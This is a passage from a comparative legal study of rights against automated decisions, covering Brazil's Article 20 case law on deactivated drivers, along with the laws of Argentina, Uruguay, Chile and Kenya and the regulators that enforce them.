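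European law reached a comparable compromise only in 2025, with *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. That judgment entitles the Austrian customer to learn how the agency used her data, whereas the Brazilian ruling of 2014 entitled consumers only to the data and their sources.

A second credit-scoring judgment, from 2016 (REsp 1.304.736), made suing harder. Consumers who asked a court to order an agency to disclose information about a score had to show that they had first requested the information from the agency and allowed a reasonable time for an answer. They also had to show that they were refused credit because of the score. The first condition closely resembles the one in today's dispute over whether a driver must ask the platform for a review before suing.

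This history fits the hypothesis of Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, since Brazil had adapted the rule and was already familiar with its principles. But Brazil's courts are also unusually easy to use, so familiarity cannot fully explain the number of cases. People can bring claims worth up to 20 times the monthly minimum wage to a small-claims court without a lawyer and pay no court fees at first instance.

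### A deactivated driver at the Superior Court of Justice

Disputes over closed driver accounts were already common when one reached the Superior Court of Justice. A law-journal commentary, *O descredenciamento sumário de motoristas de aplicativo* (2025), compares the court's judgment with state-court rulings from 2022 and 2023, in which judges had tried different solutions. The state court in Rio de Janeiro had opened a special procedure that lets it settle a question once for many similar claims.

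The case, REsp 2.135.783, came from the Federal District. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, a driver complained that a platform had violated his right to a defence and to due process by removing him without proper notice. The Superior Court of Justice decided the case on 18 June 2024, with Justice Nancy Andrighi as rapporteur.

The court first had to decide whether data protection law applied, since a platform could argue that it had only ended a commercial contract for breach of its terms. It held that the information behind the removal was personal data, because the LGPD defines personal data as information about an identified or identifiable person, which includes a record of one driver's conduct. Andrighi also noted that the removal resulted from an automated analysis. Article 20 expressly covers decisions about a person's professional profile, so the driver had a right to clear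 information and to a review.

The driver also wanted notice before the platform acted. As Silva and colleagues summarise the judgment, a platform need not give prior notice when the situation involves risks to itself or its users. This is easy to defend in the worst cases. If a passenger reports an assault, the company should not have to leave the driver on the road while it waits for his reply. But "risks to the platform" is much looser, and a company could apply it to almost any suspicion of fraud, including irregular trips like those in the driver's example.

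After suspending a driver, the platform must give the driver access to the reasons and a chance to answer them, and must be open to changing its decision. This goes further than Article 20, which mentions a review but no hearing. The hearing requirement comes from Brazil's constitution, which guarantees a full defence in judicial and administrative proceedings. In 2005 the Supreme Federal Court applied that guarantee to a private association of composers that had expelled a member, so Brazilian judges were already used to the idea that a private body may owe someone a hearing before or after excluding them.

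Brazilian judges have read a European-style rule through their own ideas of due process, as Legrand would expect. The result is still close to the Dutch one, although the Brazilian court asked whether the driver had been able to defend himself, while the Dutch test was whether a person had intervened. The main difference is that in Brazil the hearing can come after the driver has stopped earning.

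Fisher Phillips reports that the court ruled in the driver's favour, but the court sided with him only on the principle and upheld his removal from the platform. The platform had considered his explanations and still concluded that he had broken its terms of conduct, and the court did not find it abusive to remove him for that. Some lower courts have since cited the judgment to demand reasons and a review, while others have cited it to uphold a removal because the platform told the driver what he had done wrong and offered an internal appeal.

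How useful a review is depends on the evidence. In one driver's case against Uber, the TJMG, the state court of Minas Gerais, accepted system records and screens from the app as proof of the driver's alleged conduct. It reasoned that most of the evidence would naturally take this form because the whole relationship was digital. This is practical, but it lets the company prove that its software was right by producing the software's own records. A driver accused of irregular trips would need the underlying location and payment data to show a mistake, and the company holds that data.

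### How the courts use Article 20

Silva and colleagues give the best available picture of what happened next. Their study is the fifth round of a project by Cedis-IDP, a Brazilian research centre on law and the internet, and the legal search company Jusbrasil. They searched decisions published between 2 October 2024 and 1 October 2025 for the name or number of the LGPD and for general terms such as "personal data protection". They found 24,634 documents, up from 15,921 the year before.

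They then kept only judgments, by a single trial judge or an appeal panel, that cited a specific article of the LGPD and discussed the law in some depth, which left 5,555. An AI system did most of the sorting, and 18 volunteer researchers and the project team checked samples of its work. In a random sample of 300 decisions, the system was right about 94% of the time on relevance and on which articles a judgment cited.

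The 94% average is weak evidence about a category as small as Article 20, which accounts for about 4% of the judgments, so the figures below are best read as approximate. The study covers only decisions that the courts made public. It leaves out settlements, trial judges' orders that restore an account while a case continues, and cases decided on contract or consumer law without citing the LGPD. The researchers warn that errors may remain despite their checks.

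Within those limits, the finding is clear enough. Of the 5,555 judgments, 613 explicitly cited one of the rights that the LGPD gives to individuals. The right to a review of automated decisions came first:

| Right | Judgments that cite it |
|---|---|
| Review of automated decisions | 230 |
| Correction of data | 144 |
| Anonymisation, blocking or deletion | 127 |
| Access to data | 121 |
| Information about how data are used | 109 |

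This is striking, given how little litigation Article 22 has produced in Europe. Cases on automated decisions are still a small share of Brazilian data protection litigation, most of which concerns fraud, leaks and credit registers. None of that year's sampled judgments on individual rights came from a higher court, so the sample includes no further ruling on the subject from the Superior Court of Justice. The court's 2024 judgment also lacks the formal binding force of its main credit-scoring rulings, which it issued under a procedure for repeated claims. Lower courts can therefore depart from the 2024 judgment more easily, and some do.

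State courts, which handle ordinary civil and consumer disputes, issued 65% of the 230 judgments, and labour courts issued 34%. The cases fall into three broad groups: drivers and couriers who lost access to an app, people and businesses who lost a social media or online sales account, and consumers who challenged a credit score.

Credit cases are the largest group that the study counts separately, with 94 judgments, and the group in which Article 20 has the least effect. Most of these claimants objected to a negative entry on a debt-negotiation platform or to the sale of their data. Silva and colleagues found that judges in such cases often mention the right to a review as a consumer protection, but then rule on more familiar rights, such as access, correction or deletion. Some of this is reasonable, because a person whose score rests on a debt she has already paid needs a correction more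 than a review. But roughly two-fifths of the judgments in the headline figure are therefore weak evidence of whether anyone can contest an automated decision.

The remaining 136 or so are a better test. When a platform has blocked an account, courts tend to rely directly on Article 20 to demand reasons and a human review. Some have held that an automated block is unlawful if the worker had no chance to present a defence or get a human review, and have awarded damages and ordered the platform to reactivate the account at once. These judges have in effect brought back part of what the president vetoed. The veto removed an express duty to use human reviewers in every case, but it did not make every automated check count as a review. A platform could object that Congress let the veto stand and that courts should respect it, but a judge can do so and may still find that a particular check was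 worthless.

A dispute over a rental car shows that the article also applies far outside the platform economy. A customer in Minas Gerais booked a car online and received a confirmation, but the agency refused to hand over the car because of an "internal data analysis". When she asked what that meant, the company said the LGPD prevented it from telling her. In September 2025 the judge found that the refusal came from automated processing, and that the company had used a law meant to protect her to protect itself. She won damages because the company had not been transparent and had refused a review. She did not have to prove that the analysis was wrong, which would have been nearly impossible without seeing it.

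### Labour courts and the platform workers

In the labour courts, platforms that connect workers with customers are the defendants in 80% of the Article 20 cases. The workers usually ask the court to recognise them as employees and order the platform to pay what it would owe an employee on dismissal. Silva and colleagues describe the LGPD as secondary in most of these judgments. The law helps the court decide whether the platform ended the relationship lawfully and how much compensation the platform owes, but it does not determine whether the worker is an employee.

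In August 2025, for example, a regional labour court in Ceará overturned a trial judgment against a driver who had lost his account. It recognised him as an employee and held that his automated dismissal was unlawful. Article 20 supported the second finding, because the platform had excluded him without a hearing or adequate reasons. Labour law contributed more to his victory than the automated decision rule did, since a finding of employment brings dismissal pay that no data protection statute provides.

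Claimants have also won cases in which the court did not cite Article 20. A small-claims appeal panel in Paraná heard the case of a truck driver who could not get loads because a risk-management company had put him on an internal restriction list. He had been told he was listed because of a 2017 robbery in which he was the victim. The panel required the company to prove that it had acted lawfully, as the LGPD allows. It awarded him damages for improper use of his data, relying on the rules about accuracy, purpose and discrimination. A court in São Paulo state relied on the LGPD's general standards of lawful processing when it ordered a social network to restore a teacher's professional account.

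The figure of 230 therefore includes credit cases in which the article is little more than a reference, and omits cases in which other parts of the same law gave people much of what a review would have.

Some claimants who might have used Article 20 did not benefit from it. A driver in Mato Grosso do Sul tried to reactivate an old account and found that a stranger's phone number had been linked to his taxpayer number for more than three years. The platform's facial recognition had detected an irregularity and automatically blocked the account. The court called the block a legitimate precaution and rejected the whole claim because he had not proved any concrete harm from the misuse of his data. The judgment cites the LGPD only on damages. A review under Article 20 would have been more useful to him because it would have examined whether he was responsible for the irregularity.

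### Whether she must ask the platform first

The courts disagree most sharply about what the driver must do before she sues. Some judges hold that blocking her automatically, without giving her a chance to defend herself, is itself a wrong. Others refuse compensation unless she proves that she formally asked the platform for a review.

The stricter view follows the wording of Article 20, which grants a right to "request" a review, and a company cannot refuse a request that nobody has made. It also keeps disputes that a support desk could settle in a day out of court. But a driver may not know that software made the decision, and a company that hides this would benefit from doing so. An internal appeal may also be just a form that produces an automatic reply. The judgment of June 2024 points towards the more generous view, because the court expected the platform to give reasons and allow a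 defence after a suspension, but the dispute continues.

A sensible compromise would be to require a prior request only where the platform had told the driver that the decision was automated and given her a working way to challenge it. None of the judgments in the study has yet set out such a test. Until one does, her safest option is to send a written request, keep a copy, and sue if the answer is late or empty. She does not have to complain to the regulator before suing.

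### The regulator's unfinished work

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, could settle much of this by regulation, defining what counts as a review, setting a deadline for it, and specifying when a person must carry it out. From November 2024 to January 2025, while Congress was debating a separate AI bill, the ANPD held a public consultation on automated decisions and artificial intelligence. It has not yet issued rules on Article 20 based on the responses. Credit protection, another subject on which the courts disagree, is also on its agenda for 2025 and 2026, but Silva and colleagues report that the rule-making may take up to two years to begin.

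Congress created the ANPD in 2019, its first directors took office in late 2020, and it became legally independent in 2022. It issued its first sanction in 2023, against Telekall, which had offered lists of WhatsApp contacts for election advertising. None of its known sanctions is based on Article 20. The ANPD can act quickly, as it did in July 2024 when it temporarily stopped Meta from using Brazilians' personal data to train AI, but that case concerned the use of data for training rather than a decision about an individual.

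A lack of complaints does not explain the silence. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision* (2025), a draft of its adequacy decision for Brazil, reports that the ANPD has received around 400 complaints and 100 requests from individuals a month since it opened a simpler online platform in July 2024. These figures cover the whole LGPD, with no breakdown of how many concern automated decisions. The ANPD's rules class any violation of an individual's rights as at least "medium" in seriousness, so it could fine a platform for ignoring requests for review.

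The LGPD caps fines at 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil and at 50 million reais per infringement, which Fisher Phillips put at about $8.7 million. That is roughly a hundredth of the Dutch fine against Uber. Even a determined Brazilian regulator would struggle to deter a multinational with a single fine, but the law also lets it suspend or prohibit the data processing, which could hurt the company far more.

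The courts cannot fully replace it. A judge can reactivate one driver's account without examining the fraud software that flagged her, and the company can keep using that software for everyone else. Brazilian law does allow collective claims over data protection rights, but individuals brought roughly 92% of the cases on those rights in the study. Losing some of these cases may cost a company less than changing the system.

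### What the European Commission saw in Article 20

The European Commission adopted its adequacy decision for Brazil, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/179* (2026), on 26 January 2026. The September 2025 draft assesses Article 20 in one paragraph, which describes the Brazilian rule as "similar" to Article 22, quotes the right to request a review, and mentions the duty to disclose criteria and the general ban on discriminatory processing. The paragraph does not discuss the Brazilian rule's lack of a prohibition or the fact that a human need not carry out the review.

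The European Commission had reason to treat the matter lightly. A company that uses data collected in the EU to make automated decisions about people will usually deal with them directly, and the GDPR then applies to it wherever it is based. A European customer of a Brazilian lender could therefore usually rely on Article 22 itself. The legal test for adequacy also requires only that a country's system as a whole give equivalent protection, not a "point-to-point replication" of EU rules.

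The draft is less convincing on trade secrets. It concludes that secrecy cannot justify refusing a person's request, because the ANPD may audit a company that withholds information on that ground. But Article 20 provides for the audit because a company may withhold some information, and the audit looks for discrimination. If the software mistook the driver's detours around a flooded road for fraud, an auditor might find no discrimination, and the driver would still not know why she lost her account. The draft also cites Brazil's freedom of information law to show that secrecy does not justify every refusal, but that law mainly concerns documents held by public bodies.

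The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, noticed part of the problem. Its November 2025 opinion was favourable overall, but it wanted the Commission to clarify and monitor some points, including the effect of commercial secrecy on people's rights (Ravia and Hammer, 2025, *EDPB Issues a Favorable Opinion on EU-Brazil Data-Transfer Adequacy*).

Brazil obtained free data flows from Europe even though its provision does not require human review, the central point of the European model. Pressure to restore that requirement therefore has to come from inside Brazil. So far it has come mostly from drivers and other individuals who sued over closed accounts.

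## Argentina, Uruguay and Chile: old and new versions of the rule

Argentina adopted its rule on automated decisions in 2000, Uruguay in 2008 and Chile in 2024. The driver cannot use Argentina's rule against the app because it does not apply to private companies, even though it has had the most time to become established. She can use Uruguay's. Chile's would help her most, but in November 2026 the Chilean Congress voted to postpone it.

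### What the three texts cover

Article 20 of Argentina's data protection law, Congreso de la Nación's *Ley 25.326* (2000), prohibits court rulings and administrative acts that assess human conduct if their "sole basis" is computerised processing that defines a person's profile or personality. Any act that breaks the rule is "incurably void", a consequence not specified in Article 22 of the GDPR. If a ministry stopped someone's benefit solely because of a computer profile, that person could ask a court to treat the decision as having no effect.

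Article 16 of Uruguay's *Ley N° 18331* (2008), as reproduced by IMPO, the state publications office, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based on automated assessments of their personality. Its examples include work performance, credit, reliability and conduct, which closely fit the case of a driver accused of fraud. She may challenge "administrative acts or private decisions" based only on such a profile, and may learn both the criteria and "the program used". The article does not specify who must hear her challenge or require a person to reconsider the decision.

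Chile's Article 8 bis, in Diario Oficial's *Ley Núm. 21.719* (2024), has the same heading and three exceptions as the Spanish version of Article 22.

| | Argentina, Article 20 | Uruguay, Article 16 | Chile, Article 8 bis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Courts and public bodies | Public bodies and companies | Public bodies and companies |
| Solely automated? | Yes | Yes, for the right to challenge | The text does not require it |
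| Exceptions | None | None | Contract; explicit consent; authorising law |
| What the person gets | A void decision | A challenge, the criteria and the program | An explanation, human intervention, a hearing and a review |

The Chilean article leaves out "solely", a restriction that the European Parliament failed to relax in the GDPR. A Chilean court could therefore apply the article when a manager closes an account on the software's advice, or when an official follows a risk score, as officials did in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Companies will probably argue that a decision a person signs is not automated, and so falls outside the heading's "automated individual decisions", and the text allows either reading.

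It also leaves open whether the rule is a prohibition. People have a right "to object to and not to be subject to" these decisions, which combines the two readings that European scholars argued over before the SCHUFA ruling. The safeguards, however, clearly apply in all cases, including decisions that a law authorises, so a company that relies on the contract exception would still owe the driver an explanation and human intervention.

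### Borrowing through France and Spain

*Follow the Leader?* (Carrillo and Jackson, 2022), a study of data protection law in 20 Latin American countries, traces the Argentine and Uruguayan statutes to the EU's 1995 Directive. This is fair for the statutes as a whole, but the wording of the two articles on automated decisions suggests other sources.

Argentina's rule is closest to the French article of 1978, which also refers to human conduct and to a profile or personality. Only the heading, on challenging personal assessments, resembles the Spanish data protection law of the time. Unlike the French article, the Argentine rule leaves out private decisions and lets judges use an automated profile as one input among others. The Spanish law and the Directive also covered private decisions, so Argentina had several models for including them.

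The European rule reached Uruguay through Spain. The original version of Uruguay's article, in Parlamento del Uruguay's *Ley Nº 18.331* (2008), follows Article 13 of Spain's 1999 data protection law almost word for word. The Spanish text already included the right to learn the criteria and the program, so this apparent improvement on the European rule did not originate in Uruguay.

The Spanish article covered decisions with legal effects *or* a significant effect on the person. Uruguay's version omits the "or", so a literal reader would require both. The driver would still be covered, because closing her account ends a contract. A rejected loan applicant has no contract to lose and might find it harder to show a legal effect.

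The 2008 version of Uruguay's article covered processing "automated or not". In 2010, parliament limited it to automated processing and removed a paragraph, again Spanish in origin, that allowed an assessment of someone's behaviour to serve as evidence only if that person asked for it. Before 2010, a Uruguayan driver could therefore have argued that a fraud assessment was inadmissible against her, an objection the driver in Minas Gerais could not raise.

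### Habeas data

Latin American lawyers also had habeas data, a court action that lets people see and correct records about themselves. The name means roughly "bring me the data", and the action was modelled on habeas corpus, which challenges unlawful detention. Carrillo and Jackson explain that habeas data applied first to the state and later to private bodies too.

Argentina added it to its constitution in 1994 as a form of *amparo*, a fast action to protect fundamental rights. The law of 2000 set out the detailed procedure. Peruzzotti (2024), in *Actualidad en materia de protección de datos personales en Argentina*, considers it innovative for its time despite the criticism it has attracted. The driver first asks the company for her data. If the company does not answer within ten calendar days, or answers inadequately, she can go to court. If she asks it to correct an error, it has five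 working days to do so.

The constitution and the law limit the action to public databases and private ones "intended to provide reports", a phrase that seems to describe a credit bureau better than a ride-hailing company. Under a 2001 decree, however, the phrase also covers private databases that go beyond purely personal use.

Uruguay's constitution contains no such action, so parliament created it by statute. Carrillo and Jackson date it to 2008, but Parlamento del Uruguay's *Ley Nº 17.838* (2004), on commercial reports, already included the action. Under the 2008 law, the company has five working days to hand over the data or correct them.

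Habeas data gives the driver about half of what she needs. The company must give her the whole record and explain its terms plainly. She may then discover that a faulty location signal made her trips look irregular, and she can demand a correction. But correcting the record does not reopen her account. If the data are accurate and the software drew a bad conclusion, there may be nothing to correct, although she could argue that the label "fraud" is itself false data.

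The wording of the Uruguayan law also gives lawyers a reason to prefer this route. The articles on access and correction each provide that the person can bring a habeas data action if the company misses the deadline, but Article 16 has no such provision. A lawyer whose client needs a quick result would sensibly ask for access or correction, even if the client's real complaint was about an automated decision. Some disputes about automated decisions may therefore never appear under Article 16.

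### What the regulators can do

Argentina's regulator took a similar route in January 2019, when it said in Resolution 4/2019 that people can ask for an explanation of the logic behind a solely automated decision that harms them. It based this on Article 15 of the law, which governs the information people receive when they request their data, rather than on Article 20. The choice makes sense because Article 15 is not limited to courts and public bodies. The driver in Buenos Aires can therefore ask the company why it closed her account, but Article 20 gives her no way to contest the closure.

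In Uruguay, parliament made the change. According to a note by the law firm Andersen, *Modificaciones a la Ley de Protección de Datos Personales*, people could previously obtain the criteria behind an automated decision only after challenging it. Since January 2023, controllers have had to disclose the criteria, procedures and technical solutions beforehand if the processing may lead to a significant automated decision. In Brazil, by contrast, drivers may still have to find out for themselves that software made the decision. Uruguay's reform also let the regulator set criteria and procedures for automated processing.

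Neither regulator can impose a fine that would matter much to a large company. The Argentine law of 2000 caps fines at 100,000 pesos, which was worth $100,000 at the time, but inflation has since wiped out nearly all of that value. Uruguay set its maximum in units that rise with inflation, but Carrillo and Jackson put it at only about $57,000. The Argentine regulator can also suspend or close a database, which would worry a company far more than a fine.

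It is much less clear how often people have relied on either article. Carrillo and Jackson studied legislation rather than complaints or judgments, and automated decisions are not among the nine GDPR features they looked for. Without a count like the Brazilian one, it would be a mistake to conclude that the two articles go unused, or to infer from their age that they are well established.

### Facial recognition in Buenos Aires

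The best-known Argentine case about an automated system depended on laws other than the rule on automated decisions. In 2019 the city of Buenos Aires began comparing live camera images with photographs of people on the national list of fugitives. That year the police held Guillermo Ibarrola for six days because the list contained his identity number instead of that of another man with the same name. A habeas data action could have corrected the entry, but he had no reason to suspect the error until the police stopped him.

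In 2020 the Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino, a digital rights group, challenged the whole system through an amparo. Judge Elena Liberatori ruled in September 2022 that the city's use of it was unconstitutional, and an appeal court upheld the ruling in April 2023. The main problem was that the city had started using the system without first assessing its effects on people's rights, and before the supervisory bodies required by local law were working. The appeal court also wanted an investigation into whether the software affected some groups differently before the city used it again.

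Article 20 would have been an awkward basis for this case because facial recognition identifies a person but does not define their personality, and a police officer still makes the stop. Even a successful claim under the article would have voided only one decision, while the amparo stopped the system for everyone. Individual drivers in Brazil have struggled to get that kind of remedy.

The case also complicates Kahn-Freund's theory, because the claim succeeded against a city government. But an organised group brought the claim, as his theory would predict. In Uruguay the same group could not have relied on the data protection law, which excludes databases kept for public security.

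### Why governments reformed their laws

Carrillo and Jackson asked why Latin American countries kept following Europe after the GDPR. They concluded that the European approach felt familiar because habeas data had already made control over personal information a matter of fundamental rights, that legislators regarded the European rules as the most modern and protective available, and that trade mattered least. Europe hardly featured among the main trading partners of Argentina, Brazil and Mexico. Only Argentina and Uruguay had adequacy decisions, and Carrillo and Jackson knew of no other country in the region that had applied for one.

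Their conclusion fits the region better than it fits those two countries. They themselves report that Uruguay passed its 2008 law expressly in the hope of an adequacy decision, and that the later Argentine bills aimed to keep the one Argentina had. Spain also had a commercial interest. In 2015 the Ibero-American data protection network, which Spain helps lead, planned to promote the European model partly because this would help Spanish companies transfer data.

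A government's official reasons for a law also don't always show what it copied. When Chile's president sent a reform bill to Congress in 2017, her message cited the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and did not mention EU law. But the bill borrowed several parts of the GDPR, and the article that Congress passed still has the GDPR's heading.

The 2022 study called a new Argentine law "merely a question of time", but the 2000 law is still in force. The government sent Congress another bill with an explanatory message (Gobierno de Argentina, 2023). Further proposals followed, including the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina's *Ley de Protección de los Datos Personales* (2026) and a second bill with the same title. In January 2024 the European Commission confirmed Argentina's adequacy decision without a new law, which made reform less urgent. Brazil has since obtained its own adequacy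 decision, so interest in adequacy was probably greater than it looked in 2022.

Chile's law ended up closer to European law than Carrillo and Jackson expected. The bill they examined did not cover companies abroad, but the law Congress passed in 2024 covers those that offer services to people in Chile or monitor their behaviour, so a ride-hailing company could not avoid it by keeping its offices abroad.

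### A Chilean law without a regulator

The Chilean law was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, and its new data protection agency should have been operating by 1 June. Marusic (2026) reports in *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales* that the agency still did not exist in August. Associations of large companies asked for a delay, arguing that without a regulator they could not be sure what the law required. The government needed a new statute to grant the delay.

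In October a Senate committee unanimously backed a one-year postponement that left the law's duties unchanged, according to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026). The bill also increased the agency's council from three members to five. Congress chose a shorter delay, to 15 October 2027, as 24 Horas reported in *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026). The final vote came less than two weeks before the law was due to start. El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) adds that the government must appoint the council early, so that the agency can explain before October 2027 how it will apply the law.

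The companies had a point about Article 8 bis, because a lender can't easily tell whether it covers loan officers who follow a score, and guidance from the agency would help. But a company doesn't need a regulator to start explaining its decisions or to train someone to review them. The state's failure to set up the agency on time has now delayed these duties too. A column in El Mostrador, *Ley de Datos Personales* (2026), argued that the extra ten and a half months make sense only if the government uses them to appoint the council, open the agency and publish guidance.

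People who deal with the Chilean state already have another way to get an explanation. In June 2026 the Transparency Council, which oversees access to public information, reported gaps in what public bodies disclose about their automated and semi-automated systems. Its president, Natalia González, said the constitution makes the grounds and procedures of official decisions public even when they involve algorithms, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026). She said people are entitled to know how the systems used in areas such as benefits, pensions, medical leave and school places work and what data they use, unless a legal ground for secrecy applies. This principle also covers systems that only assist an official, which Article 22 usually does not.

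The driver's company is private, so she cannot use this route. Until October 2027 she can rely on Chile's 1999 data protection law, which created no regulator, and on a constitutional right to data protection that Congress added in 2018. She can ask a court to enforce that right through Chile's general action for fundamental rights, but she would have to persuade the judge that the right entitles her to an explanation and a review.

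## Kenya: an active regulator and a little-tested provision

Unlike Chile, Kenya already has an active data protection agency. By January 2026 the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) had received 9,061 complaints and issued 184 compensation orders, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). On paper, Kenya's automated decision rule, section 35 of the Data Protection Act 2019, gives the driver more protection than the Brazilian and Argentine rules do. But no known ODPC ruling or final court judgment depends on it. Kenyans have halted several large automated systems, mostly by relying on other provisions.

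### A European right with a British procedure

Section 35, as printed in Kenya Law's *Data Protection Act* (2019), opens much like Article 22 of the GDPR, with the same right and the same exceptions for contracts, authorising laws and consent. The rest closely follows section 14 of the United Kingdom's Data Protection Act 2018, which set out safeguards for automated decisions that a law requires or authorises.

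| | GDPR, Article 22 | UK Act of 2018, section 14 | Kenyan Act, section 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solely automated decisions covered | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | Only those that a law requires or authorises | Those with legal or significant effects |
| Written notice after the decision | Not in the article | Yes | Yes |
| What the person can ask for | Human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest | Reconsideration, or a new decision that is not solely automated | The same as in the UK |
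| Time limit for asking | None | One month from the notice | "After a reasonable period" |

The Kenyan drafters extended the British procedure to every solely automated decision with significant effects, including decisions based on a contract or consent, which in the UK had stayed under Article 22. A ride-hailing company would probably argue that it needed the decision for its contract with the driver, but even if that argument succeeds, the company must tell her in writing that software alone closed her account.

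She can then ask for a new decision that is not solely automated, and the company must "comply with the request". Running the same software again would not be enough. She would be unwise to ask the company only to "reconsider", because the Act does not require a human to do the reconsidering.

The drafters were less careful with the deadline. Read literally, section 35 makes her wait a reasonable period after the notice before she can ask for anything. They presumably meant "within a reasonable period", and CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, reads it that way in *A Comparative Perspective On Privacy Safeguards in Kenya and Uganda*. Uganda's law gives people 21 days. The Kenyan company's deadline to respond is also an unspecified "reasonable period", although it must answer a request for access to data within seven days.

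It is unclear whether section 35 prohibits these decisions or only lets people object to them. Most of the section describes what happens after an automated decision, which gives a Kenyan court a reason to choose the weaker reading. A driver could respond that this procedure applies only to decisions that fall under an exception, and that all others are forbidden.

### What counts as automated

The government added detail in regulations made in 2021. Regulation 22, in Kenya Law's *The Data Protection (General) Regulations* (2022), requires companies to give people meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, and to let them obtain human intervention and express their point of view. Companies must also prevent errors, use suitable statistical methods and eliminate discriminatory effects. Kenya made these duties, while similar language about statistics and discrimination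 appears only in the preamble of the GDPR, which is not binding by itself.

The same regulation defines an automated decision as one made "without any human involvement". Under that definition, the involvement of the two Uber employees in Amsterdam would have taken the case outside regulation 22, whether or not they affected the outcome. However, the definition applies only to regulation 22. Section 35 itself says "solely", and a Kenyan court could read that word as the European authorities do.

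The regulator prefers the European reading. ODPC's *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in July, describes automated decisions as those without "meaningful" human involvement, and says that whoever hears a challenge must have authority to change the decision. In one of its invented examples, a bank whose fraud software automatically suspends customers' accounts has to train its staff to handle requests for human review, which is very close to what the driver needs. But guidance cannot amend a regulation, so a company with a reviewer in name only could still rely on the narrower definition.

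Section 35 is also missing from the Act's main list of rights in section 26, which covers information, access, objection, correction and deletion. A company must tell people about the listed rights when it collects their personal data, so it need not mention section 35 at that stage. The regulations provide standard forms for requesting access, correction and several other things, but none for challenging an automated decision.

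### The regulator's record

By January 2026 the ODPC had issued 357 determinations (formal rulings on complaints), 134 enforcement notices and 20 penalty notices. It had settled another 84 cases through alternative dispute resolution. The determinations and settlements amount to about 5% of the complaints received. CIPIT describes more than 9,000 complaints as resolved. If that is right, most of them ended without a formal ruling.

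The published rulings mostly concern other kinds of misuse. *Unauthorised marketing, consent violations top ODPC 2024 Determinations report* (Ndungu, 2025) describes the regulator's analysis of 34 determinations from 2024, in which unauthorised marketing and missing consent were the most common violations. About 47% of the determinations led to compensation, ranging from 25,000 to 1.2 million shillings. One woman received 500,000 shillings after an events company used her photograph in its advertising. Clyde & Co's *The Data Protection Commissioner’s Strict Pursuit of Personal Data Processing Claims* (2025) describes similar disputes, including one about a school that used a child's data in its advertising.

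Five web searches aimed at the ODPC's determinations and the Kenyan law reports found one petition that relies on section 35, but no determination or final judgment whose outcome depends on it. The searches did not cover the full text of all 357 determinations, or of the 143 judgments that Kenya Law lists as citing the Act. These may include a decision on section 35, but if so, it has attracted little attention.

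Complaining to the ODPC has advantages for the driver. She can complain orally, the regulator must finish its investigation within 90 days, and the Act allows compensation for distress as well as lost income. Oraro & Company's *High Court Affirms Extent of ODPC’s Powers and Jurisdiction* reports that in 2025 the High Court dismissed a challenge to the regulator's powers. But the court also checks how the regulator uses them. According to MZIZI Africa, it quashed a ruling against a medical laboratory because the ODPC had not shared its investigation report.

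Kenya's fines are a weak deterrent, especially for multinationals. The maximum is five million shillings (roughly $40,000) or, for a business, the lower of that sum and 1% of annual turnover. Under the GDPR, the maximum is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover. Compensating thousands of drivers could cost a multinational far more than a Kenyan fine.

### A Bolt driver who won twice

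The Kenyan case closest to the driver's story concerned a data breach, not an automated decision. Kennedy Wainaina Mbugua drove for Bolt, a competitor of Uber. He complained that the company had shared his personal information with people who used it to take over his account and lock him out, according to Mwanaspoti's *Bolt to pay driver Sh500,000 for data breach, ordered to boost safeguards*. The ODPC found that Bolt had not met its data protection duties and awarded him 500,000 shillings.

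He also went to the Transport Licensing Appeals Board, a tribunal that hears disputes about transport licences. The tribunal ordered Bolt to pay him 6,000 shillings for each of the 168 days he had been out of work in 2023, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*. That comes to just over a million shillings, twice what the data regulator awarded. The tribunal accepted his arguments about data privacy and about Bolt's failure to meet the rules for licensed transport companies.

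A driver whose account was closed by software could try both routes. Transport law may be more useful, because the tribunal awarded a sum for each lost day of work without having to decide how much a human had been involved. But Mbugua was the victim of a fraud. The tribunal might be less sympathetic to a driver whom the company accuses of fraud, and she would then need section 35 to find out why the company accused her.

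### Why borrowers complain about the calls

Digital lending ought to produce many cases under section 35. Lenders use software to approve or refuse small loans and to set their size and price, often within minutes. In its guidance, the ODPC gives the example of a lender that scores applicants on their mobile money transactions and phone use. It says the lender must tell applicants about the scoring and their right to human review.

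The known complaints about lenders concern their use of people's contact details. In a 2024 case, Eric Kariuki received so many calls about a loan he had not taken that he had to switch off his phone. Ogeka Law (2026) describes a complaint against Platinum Credit over repeated calls and marketing messages. CIPIT records another against KCB Bank, over harassment by a firm that handled data for the bank.

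Harassment is much easier to notice, and someone who gets thirty calls a day has a call log to prove it. A refused applicant sees a short message on a screen and may assume that she earns too little or that the lender has run out of money. Unless the lender sends the written notice that section 35 requires, she has little reason to suspect that she has any legal rights in the matter.

She also has less to gain. A new decision might get her a loan of a few thousand shillings, weeks after she needed it, and in the meantime she can try another app. If debt collectors humiliate someone in front of relatives, that person can claim compensation for distress. Many people who complain about harassment were never refused a loan, since lenders mostly chase borrowers and their friends and family.

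Evidence is another obstacle. Kariuki lost because he could not prove that the calls came from the lender, Lemon Cash. The ODPC dismissed his complaint even though the company had denied investigators access to its systems and the Act makes it an offence to withhold information the regulator requests. If a lender can keep its call records from investigators, an applicant has little hope of learning how its scoring model works.

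The available evidence suggests that lenders are not sending notices and reviewing refusals properly, so the small number of complaints probably isn't a sign of compliance. CIPIT cites research that found digital lenders among the businesses least likely to have registered with the regulator, which is a much simpler duty.

The ODPC can act without a complaint. In October 2022 it asked the company behind the lending apps KeCredit and FairKash to demonstrate how far it complied with the Act, according to the High Court of Kenya's judgment in *Mulla Pride Limited v Office of the Data Protection Commissioner* (2025). It could also ask every large lender for the section 35 notices that the lender sent in the previous month. A lender that refuses loans automatically but has no notices would need to explain why it has none.

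### Health insurance premiums set by an algorithm
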